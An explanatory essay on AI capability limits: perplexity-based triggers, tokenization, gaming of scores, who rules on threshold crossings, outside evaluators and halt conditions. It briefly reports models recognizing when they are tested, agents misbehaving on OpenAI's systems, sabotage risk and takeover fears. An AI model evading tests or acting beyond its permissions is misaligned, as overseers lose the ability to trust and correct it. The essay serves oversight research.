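In his second text, on 22 November, he suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements". They would also agree on what they had to achieve before exceeding it, such as finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Further limits would follow. He also wanted developers to agree on how to evaluate the next generation of models and test the safety arguments for them by the time anyone first used those models.

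### How perplexity works

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the token that comes next had probability p, the model's loss on it is −ln p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and large when p is near 0.

Log-perplexity is the average loss, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains. For a text of T tokens:

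log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, which is the average loss per token. Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Its losses are 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, so its log-perplexity is 1.07 and its perplexity is 2.9. Its average uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among three equally likely tokens.

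This may be connected to the ability to do mathematics or attack a computer. Pachocki argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to compress an enormous amount of data, and that other techniques mainly harness it. Compression and prediction are equivalent. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that a token with probability p takes at least −log₂ p bits to encode, so a model that predicts a text better can store it in a smaller file. To predict difficult text well, a model has to learn the regularities behind it.

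Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores, though companies usually keep such scores secret. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main ones. The table's perplexities and probabilities follow from the formula. The last column shows the probability that would produce the same score if the model gave it to every correct token.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Equivalent probability |
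|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The level at which groundbreaking mathematics began | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Window where Pachocki expects new transformative abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

The units are easy to confuse, so an agreement that gave a number without its unit would be ambiguous. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, called the published figures perplexity scores, but they are log-perplexities. Perplexity can't go below 1, the score of a model that predicts every token with certainty. The figures use natural logarithms, so 0.70 becomes 1.01 in bits, the unit Greene uses.

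### How much warning the scores give

OpenAI measured the log-perplexity of 13 models on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

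Getting from 0.76 to the 0.70–0.68 window would take about five or six months at the new rate, compared with about three years at the old rate. If developers set the first limit at 0.72, the 0.02 safety margin before the window would give them less than seven weeks at the new rate.

Measured by perplexity, OpenAI has been making two years of its earlier progress in under four months, so it would have passed Anthropic's threshold of "two years into one" early in 2026. But Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the same scores show little improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal over that time, mostly through later training and longer reasoning. Someone using perplexity would have underestimated progress in those years and might now be overestimating the acceleration.

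Some of the change may not be real. OpenAI acknowledged that its test text was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artifact of the measurement. Ord also pointed out that recent models train more heavily on code, which would improve their scores on a codebase. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix, and found that scores on the three correlated strongly. That makes Ord's concern about code less serious, although OpenAI's models may differ.

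Perplexity is a more useful early signal than most, because developers can track it while a base model (the product of pretraining) is still in training. But they can't tell which abilities will come with a given score. Pachocki wrote that he didn't know what would appear in the window, and that developers might not be testing for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI went further, saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores. So the first limit would be a guess about where danger begins, even if the perplexity measurement were precise.

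### What the proposal leaves open

Stanciuc noted that Pachocki hadn't said where the first limit should be or when it should start. He also hadn't settled who would measure the scores or what would happen to a company that crossed the limit. His September essay had named several possible enforcers, but OpenAI had not chosen among them. The condition for going further, a "successor" to chain-of-thought monitoring, is also too vague until someone states how much misbehavior the successor has to catch and in which models.

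OpenAI published the third text on 30 November, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Its two principles were to set evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reported that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and as people became more capable. Altman and Brockman thought even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it was vastly beyond human understanding. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future.

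The second principle is an ordinary conditional commitment. The first is more unusual, because better safeguards alone might not satisfy it. It is also harder to measure, because perplexity compares models with one another and the published scores don't show where human ability lies. Pachocki wrote in September that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence, and that a system can become very dangerous without matching people at everything. A limit "relative to people" therefore needs a second measure, which OpenAI has not proposed.

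Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, called the text a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes what OpenAI had committed to by the end of November, since a limit with no number can't stop anyone. But publishing the scores was a real step, because it gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position and gave everyone else something to debate. Don't Worry About the Vase called on Anthropic to publish its own scores or explain why perplexity is a poor measure. Anthropic had said it preferred capability tests but hadn't named a specific metric.

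### Tokens and bytes

On the day Pachocki's proposal came out, Manheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's log-perplexity scores are not directly comparable. Log-perplexity is an average per token, and each developer decides how to split text into tokens. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their scores.

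Suppose two models predict a passage of 5,200 bytes (one byte holds an ordinary English character) equally well, each with a total loss of 1,300. The first model splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the second into 1,700.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Tokens | 1,300 | 1,700 |
| Loss per token (log-perplexity) | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Bytes | 5,200 | 5,200 |
| Loss per byte | 0.25 | 0.25 |

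Models A and B differ only in where they divide text into tokens, but if we judged them by loss per token, A would look like GPT-3.5 and B like a model that could do groundbreaking mathematics.

The real gap can be larger. In *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT*, the software company Playcode counted the tokens in a 2,888-character file of TypeScript, a programming language. The file came to 681 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5 series and 1,178 for the newest version of Anthropic's Claude. If the total loss stayed the same, a score of 0.99 with OpenAI's tokens would become 0.57 with Anthropic's, well past the window where Pachocki expects new transformative abilities. This was one file, and the gap for English prose was smaller, about 1.4 to 1. But OpenAI's published scores are for code, where the difference matters most.

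A fixed limit per token would therefore stop Anthropic long before OpenAI. It would also be easy to game. Anthropic's previous system split the same file into 898 tokens, so switching to the new one would by itself lower a score by 24 percent. A developer approaching the limit could switch to longer tokens, which would raise its score without making the model less capable. OpenAI has also changed its system over the years, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published scores may not correct for this.

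The remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for every developer, so the models in the table would get the same score. Three OpenAI employees quickly answered the objection by saying that adjusting was not hard and that the company wasn't making a specific proposal. Manheim accepted that Pachocki's wording allowed for an adjustment, but thought that a good-faith effort to reach a common rule shouldn't leave others to explain why the rule has to change to be fair.

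Developers would also have to agree on the text, which is harder than measuring per byte. OpenAI's codebase is a poor choice because a company is unlikely to show its private code to its rivals. A public text would soon end up in training data, and models could partly memorize it. The most practical solution might be for an outside body to hold a varied collection of unpublished text, keep replacing it, and run every developer's models on it. That body would need access to the models before release, which makes the test harder to arrange.

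### What perplexity misses

Even a perfectly comparable score would measure only the base model. As Raschka describes it, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it use that knowledge, and the software around it lets it apply the knowledge to tasks. A developer could stop improving the base model at the limit and keep improving the later training and the software. Longer reasoning would not change the score either, since OpenAI says, according to overfeed.news, that written reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit a little below GPT-4's score, OpenAI might have reached GPT-5.2 without crossing it.

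Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit would not affect. The study covered 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. It compared their base models' perplexity scores, adjusted for differences in how models split text into tokens, with the reasoning models' results on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Perplexity and release date together explained about 90 percent of the variation in the index. Among models with the same perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best public models as a whole.

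About half the improvement (52 percent, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent) continued at fixed perplexity. If the same held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov wasn't sure it would hold. Developers who could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more money and staff into later training, and progress there might speed up. Halving the speed would still give safety researchers more time, but it wouldn't stop progress.

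Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, thought the measure would also be easy to game, because a developer could raise a model's perplexity while hardly affecting the abilities it cared about. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, however capable it is, because it gives the correct token a probability of zero. Manheim thought most other plausible measures would be easier to game, though a developer could still easily sabotage its score on a particular dataset.

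Unpublished test text would make that kind of sabotage harder, because the developer wouldn't know what to make the model bad at. But the developer could still make the model underconfident about everything by evening out its probabilities. This raises the loss on most text without changing the order of the model's guesses, and the developer can reverse it after the test. To correct for this, the testers would need to be able to readjust the model's confidence before scoring it.

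Perplexity can mislead even when nobody cheats. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a compact model of the standard type predicts some text accurately and confidently, there must be other text that it gets wrong despite very low perplexity. The paper warns against relying on perplexity to choose between models. This matters less for a trigger, because a limit only needs the average score to roughly track ability.

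Stein-Perlman objected more broadly that a limit on finished models lets research continue. Developers would keep accumulating better methods, and if another country stole them, the agreement would probably collapse just as a large jump in capabilities became possible. He preferred to cap the compute companies use or, failing that, to require a delay before they deploy new models. Manheim agreed that a limit on pretraining alone could never be enough, and favored stopping all training until developers had agreed on rules.

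One argument for perplexity still holds despite these criticisms. In September, Pachocki worried that better pretraining makes models smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning, which chain-of-thought monitors can't detect. Abilities that come from longer reasoning at least produce text to monitor. A perplexity limit would hold back the kind of progress that current monitoring handles worst, even if it didn't restrict other kinds. Developers would still need capability tests for those, which the "other measurements" would presumably have to include.

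A trigger can also be an event, such as the arrival of a new frontier model, rather than a measured level of ability. On the day OpenAI published its two principles, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. With this trigger, nobody has to decide how dangerous the model is, but the wait is the same whether the improvement is small or huge.

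## Who sets the trigger and who decides that it has been crossed

At the leading AI companies, the same few executives have a large part in both writing a trigger and deciding whether a model has met it. They also run the business that would have to slow down if it had. Countries usually separate these powers, with a legislature to write the law and courts to apply it.

### Who holds the two powers

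Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose any change to the triggers. The officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no stake in the company and elect some of its directors.

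At Anthropic, fewer people decide whether a trigger has been crossed than take part in setting it. Every three to six months, staff experts assess the company's models and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues check for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models make much of the risk unavoidable.

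OpenAI also writes its own thresholds. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, which company leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees those decisions. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework relies on early-warning tests. If a model triggers one, internal councils review and approve the company's response. None of the three companies lets anyone outside its own staff and governing bodies make these decisions.

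A company that both sets a trigger and decides whether it has been crossed can change the trigger instead of declaring it met. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research on 8 July 2026, a week before it took stock of its models for its August Risk Report. The company clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic had a reasonable argument for this, since the threshold is supposed to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that revises a rule a week before applying it is correcting a mistake or avoiding an inconvenient result.

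In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects any leading company to change or ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Mowshowitz also expects companies to act when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release. Mowshowitz still wants companies to honor a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because people rushing to release a model will find reasons to dismiss the crossing.

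### Why a test result doesn't settle the question

Suppose that 10 percent of new models are dangerous. A test flags 80 percent of the dangerous models, but it also flags 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 | 47% |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 | 2.4% |

The test catches four out of five dangerous models, but a model it flags is still slightly more likely to be safe than dangerous. Safe models are nine times as common, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

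The 47 percent chance that a flagged model is dangerous assumes that 10 percent of models are dangerous, a share nobody can measure. Someone who thinks the share is 1 percent would put the chance at 7 percent, and someone who thinks it is 30 percent would put it at 77 percent. These people could agree on every detail of the test and still rule differently on whether a model has crossed the trigger.

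The test's accuracy is also partly a guess, because testers have no set of models known to be dangerous to try it on. Models also increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, which Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists among the main limits of testing finished models. If this cut the detection rate from 80 to 40 percent, the chance that an unflagged model is dangerous would rise from 2.4 to 6.9 percent.

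Doing nothing at a 47 percent chance of danger would be a mistake if the possible harm is much larger than the loss from responding, even though the model is probably safe. In the earlier worked example, the loss from stopping was 1 and the harm was 50. If stopping averts all of the harm, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 50, or 2 percent. At 47 percent, the expected harm is 23.5, compared with a loss of 1 from stopping.

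With those numbers, even an unflagged model should get the response, because 2.4 percent is also above 2 percent. The test would have to catch about 84 percent of dangerous models for a clean result to justify going ahead.

A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. With the same accuracy, a second positive result would raise the 47 percent to 88 percent, and a negative one would lower it to about 16 percent. Since 16 percent is still far above 2 percent, the developer should put safeguards in place before retesting, keep them working during the test, and remove them only if the evidence becomes much stronger. But the second test will often share the first's weaknesses, especially if the same team designed both or the model recognizes both as tests.

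### Why a developer would rather not declare a trigger met

This calculation counts all the harm, whoever suffers it. A company bears the full cost of its response but only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose it counts a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and its managers' concern for other people. The harm it considers is 5 instead of 50, so it needs to be much surer of the danger before it responds.

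| Cost of the response | Chance of danger at which responding is best for everyone | Chance at which responding is best for the company |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (such as extra filters) | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1 | 2% | 20% |
| 2.5 | 5% | 50% |
| 5 (such as a long pause) | 10% | 100% |

At 47 percent, this company would add filters and might accept a response that cost 1. It would not declare the trigger met if that required either of the more expensive responses, even though everyone together would be better off if it did. No test result short of certainty would lead it to accept the most expensive one. Promising a strong response therefore gives the company a strong reason to decide that the trigger hasn't been met.

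Managers don't have to lie to bias the decision on whether a red line has been crossed. They can assume that 1 percent of models are dangerous instead of 10 percent, or ask for one more test before deciding. Each choice is defensible on its own, so the bias is hard for outsiders to prove and perhaps hard for the managers to notice.

Anthropic made this argument against its own earlier policy. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company thought the prospect of very burdensome safeguards, or even a pause, had given it an incentive not to declare that its models had reached higher thresholds. This was one of its reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026. A less burdensome response makes it easier to rule honestly that a threshold has been crossed, but it also gives less protection once that ruling is made.

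A smaller version of the problem remains, because Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If a model has crossed it and the public version of a Risk Report covering that model leaves out important information, Anthropic must have outsiders review the report. Anthropic can avoid a compulsory review by ruling that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Mowshowitz noted that the trust hadn't asked for a review of the August report. Anthropic has nevertheless invited outside reviews that its policy didn't require.

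### The May 2025 ruling on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, the strictest set of safeguards it had used at that time. These included better protection against theft of the model's weights and filters to block help with weapons. Anthropic activated the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make such weapons. It had not concluded that the model had crossed this threshold.

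Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The results appear in the system card for Opus 4 (the report that a developer publishes with a new model). Participants with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who could also use a version of the model without safeguards scored 63 percent. The groups were small, and writing a plan is much easier than making a working weapon, so the result could not show that the model was over the threshold. But it made it hard to argue that the model was safely below it.

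That was enough because of a change Anthropic had made in October 2024. Instead of waiting for a model to fail a fixed test, the company had to make an affirmative case that the model was sufficiently far from the threshold, so doubt counted in favor of stronger safeguards. Those safeguards were also ready, so the company could declare them necessary without holding back the model. The decision shows that a developer will act on uncertain evidence when the response is manageable. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if the response were a long pause.

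### The 2026 rulings on AI research

In 2026, Anthropic repeatedly ruled that its models had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but it was less sure each time it explained why. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for its more capable models whether or not they crossed the threshold. This meant that its response did not depend entirely on a close ruling, and a report demands much less of the company than a pause.

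In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was too small and the questions were not detailed enough. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field of research.

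By April, the automated tests had stopped being useful. *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model beat top human performance on every automated research task. It gives the model's best speedup on one code optimization task as 399 times, compared with 190 for Opus 4.6. Once a model gets top marks on every test, the tests are saturated and can't distinguish a model that is good at short tasks from one that could replace a research team.

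Anthropic concluded in the system card that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its main reason, according to a passage quoted in a Hacker News thread posted by andsoitis, was that staff had been using the model extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. *Autonomy Threat Models* reports that Anthropic also surveyed 18 people.

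Daily use is useful evidence because someone who works with a model for weeks sees it misunderstand a project or pursue a bad idea, which a short test may never reveal. But outsiders can't check such impressions, and Anthropic admitted that the basis for its ruling was hard to make clear. The people forming the impressions also work for the company that would have to respond.

Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than it had been for previous models. Anthropic thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

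### A dispute over a factor of two

The August Risk Report led to the clearest disagreement so far between a developer and an outside evaluator. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold is for AI progress to reach double its earlier rate, provided that automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems. Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

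Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

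On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The review was part of an 11-week METR study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and its results help explain why measurement alone couldn't resolve this. The evaluators examined performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their central finding, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when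 they included models from other companies.

The study tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. Both findings suggest that the threshold's other conditions may have been met, though the study ran into October and Anthropic's ruling concerned July. A company could defend either ruling with a range of 1.1 to 2.9, so it matters which way it must rule when it is unsure. When Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, it acted as if the model had. In August, Anthropic thought that exceeding the factor of two was plausible but still reported that it had not reached that level.

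METR's findings have also supported Anthropic's conclusions. In its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the company again judged the risk from automated AI research to be low and wrote that METR's tests were consistent with this.

### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

One remedy is to put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that a model is below the trigger. Scientists from several countries asked for this in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of a meeting in Beijing. They wanted developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems would not cross red lines, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

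Under this rule, a developer in the testing example could not go ahead with a flagged model just because it was probably safe. The developer would need enough evidence to bring the 47 percent down to an agreed level. The rule would also discourage halfhearted testing, because a developer that ran few tests would have little evidence that its model was safe.

Someone still has to decide whether a developer's demonstration of safety is good enough. If the developer decides, it only has to convince itself. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that people may disagree widely about what good risk assessment is. It recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate. The burden of proof can also be set too high. Nobody can prove that a capable model will never help anyone cause a catastrophe, so requiring literal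 proof would amount to a ban.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Outside evaluators traditionally tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company uses and monitors its models internally, which a tester can't see by sending questions to the finished product. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI therefore began to let evaluators work inside the companies.

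Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff would get "employee-like access" and publish the results of their assessments. Six of them began working at Anthropic, using company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported, but it can't veto their reports.

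Earlier terms for outside review were weaker. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked the review entirely. Anthropic didn't remove anything, but readers had to trust that a harsher review would also have appeared.

Redaction can still prevent readers from checking an evaluator's conclusions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which kinds of evidence were missing. The public therefore learned that METR disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold, but could not tell who was right.

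OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September, Altman had promised evaluators employee-like access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations on 16 November, each with its own task:

- Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to subvert the company's controls and whether anyone would notice.
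- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It also has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitors.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is spending six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

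The terms for publication vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish results about it. OpenAI can also request redactions, though the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full findings. Transluce takes no payment and will report which access requests OpenAI refused.

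*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Apollo's conditions. OpenAI can ask the evaluators to leave out confidential information, but it can't ask them to leave out a finding merely because it is unfavorable. The evaluators can publish what an OpenAI employee tells them in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. They can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

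Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal messages. Von Arx thought talking to employees mattered because they point out what evaluators have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the organizations over time.

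None of the four is responsible for deciding whether an OpenAI model has crossed a capability threshold. Their work concerns how models behave and whether safeguards catch bad behavior. It could make a ruling better informed, but it doesn't resolve critics' objection to OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement, which is that the company alone judges its own models.

METR examines the evidence for a particular ruling at Anthropic and can publicly disagree, but it can't overturn the ruling or delay a model. Its November review came almost four months after the date the Risk Report covered, which was too late to improve the decision it examined, though it could improve the next one. An evaluator also needs the company's cooperation to continue working there, which could make it cautious. But an outsider with the final say wouldn't bear the consequences of a false alarm, and might be too quick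 to declare that a trigger has been crossed.

### Government institutes

Some governments have their own testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They don't depend on AI companies for money, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons that nonprofits can't get. This makes them good candidates to judge biological, chemical and nuclear triggers. They have less of an advantage in judging triggers for automated AI research, where most of the evidence is inside the companies.

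Both institutes have tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. A company can limit what the institutes see and isn't bound by their findings. The institutes may also be reluctant to publish details that would help an attacker, so the public could get a conclusion with little of the evidence, as happened with METR. Some regulators have legal powers that the institutes lack, but those powers come from statutes, not from the companies' promises.

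A company could let an outside body decide whether a trigger has been crossed without waiting for a law. It would have to share its evidence before the decision and agree in advance to be bound by it. Anthropic's policy provides for independent reviewers and protects their right to disagree, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision.

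## What must happen once a trigger is crossed

If everyone agrees that a model has crossed a trigger, the developer has to do what it promised, which might be anything from publishing a report to halting its training runs. The response also has to suit the danger. For example, better filters can keep customers from getting help with a weapon, but they do nothing about a model that is speeding up its developer's own research.

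### From a report to a halt

| Response | What it costs the developer | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Published risk report | Staff time, bad publicity, some loss of secrecy | Bad decisions that outsiders know too little to challenge |
| Stronger safeguards | Engineering work, computing power for filters, less convenient access for staff | Misuse by customers and theft of the weights |
| Restricted release | Lost sales, some of them to rivals | Misuse by the public |
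| Waiting period before internal use | Slower research | Runaway self-improvement, and faults that take time to find |
| Halt to training | Idle or poorly used chips, and perhaps the company's lead | Dangers that come from having a more capable model at all |

A risk report makes a model safer only if a reader spots a mistake and someone at the company acts on it. But writing a report takes little enough work that it is reasonable to require one even when nobody is sure that a model has crossed a threshold, as with Claude Opus 4.6.

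Stronger safeguards let the developer keep selling the model. Filters sometimes block harmless requests, which annoys customers. Security mostly inconveniences staff, because protecting the weights means limiting who can work with them and on which machines. Anthropic now has restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

A developer can also release a model only to vetted customers, or hold it back altogether. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. The company loses sales during the pause, and some customers may not come back.

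The severity of a training halt depends on what it covers. If a company delays one large training run while its researchers keep developing better methods, the later run can use those methods, and the company makes up much of the lost time. Halting the research as well is much more expensive, and would be harder for outsiders to check.

### Models that only the company uses

Holding back a model's release protects the public from people who would misuse it, but the company's staff may still be using the model all day. Even before release, a thief can steal its weights, and it can help build a more capable successor. It can also misbehave on the company's own computers, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

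A rule that applies only to release could even make matters worse. Chips that would have served the new model's customers would be free for research, and the company would not hear from outside users, who might have found faults its own testers missed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, therefore wants rules that also cover internal models. As Parekh summarizes his reasoning, an internal model can go wrong or be stolen as easily as a released one.

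### When work may resume

Without a condition for lifting it, a halt either continues indefinitely or ends when the company loses patience. The company is likely to lose patience when rivals are catching up, whether or not the model has become safer.

In the bioweapons example, a vague condition would be that work resumes once the safeguards are much better. A specific one might be that outside specialists make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous advice from the model and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be only about 5 percent, so passing would be fairly strong evidence that the rate was below 1 percent.

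Because the condition is specific, anyone can tell whether the company has met it or argue that it is too weak, which they couldn't do with a phrase like "much better". If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. A critic could reasonably ask for several thousand attempts, or for a system that bans users after a few suspicious requests.

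Even people who want a long pause are often vague about when it should end. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place. Under that condition, the pause could last weeks or decades, depending on how optimistic the person judging it is.

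A vague condition for restarting can at least take account of problems nobody foresaw. A company that has promised to restart after 300 failed attacks might discover during the 250th that the model recognizes the testers. One solution is to treat the specified condition as a minimum and let someone outside the company extend the halt.

Time-based conditions can be exact. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a company must give an auditor a new model's hash, a short code that identifies its exact weights, and then wait a set number of days before using the model internally for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some faults in more capable models take longer to find. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version for a specific purpose, and a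 public body would then confirm or revoke the permission.

Everyone would know when such a wait began, what it blocked and when it ended. But it would end on schedule even if the tests had found a severe danger. The proposal mentions an alternative, a wait that lasts until the developer meets some condition. A rule could combine the two, with a minimum wait of 90 days and a longer one for any model that failed its tests.

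### Whether safeguards can be ready in time

Anthropic's first policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute. A fourfold increase takes about 7.2 months if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and about 3.6 months if it grows a hundredfold a year.

Suppose a test shows that the company will need better safeguards by the next test, and those safeguards take six months to build. With tenfold growth, they are ready more than a month early. With hundredfold growth, the company has to stop for about ten weeks until they are ready.

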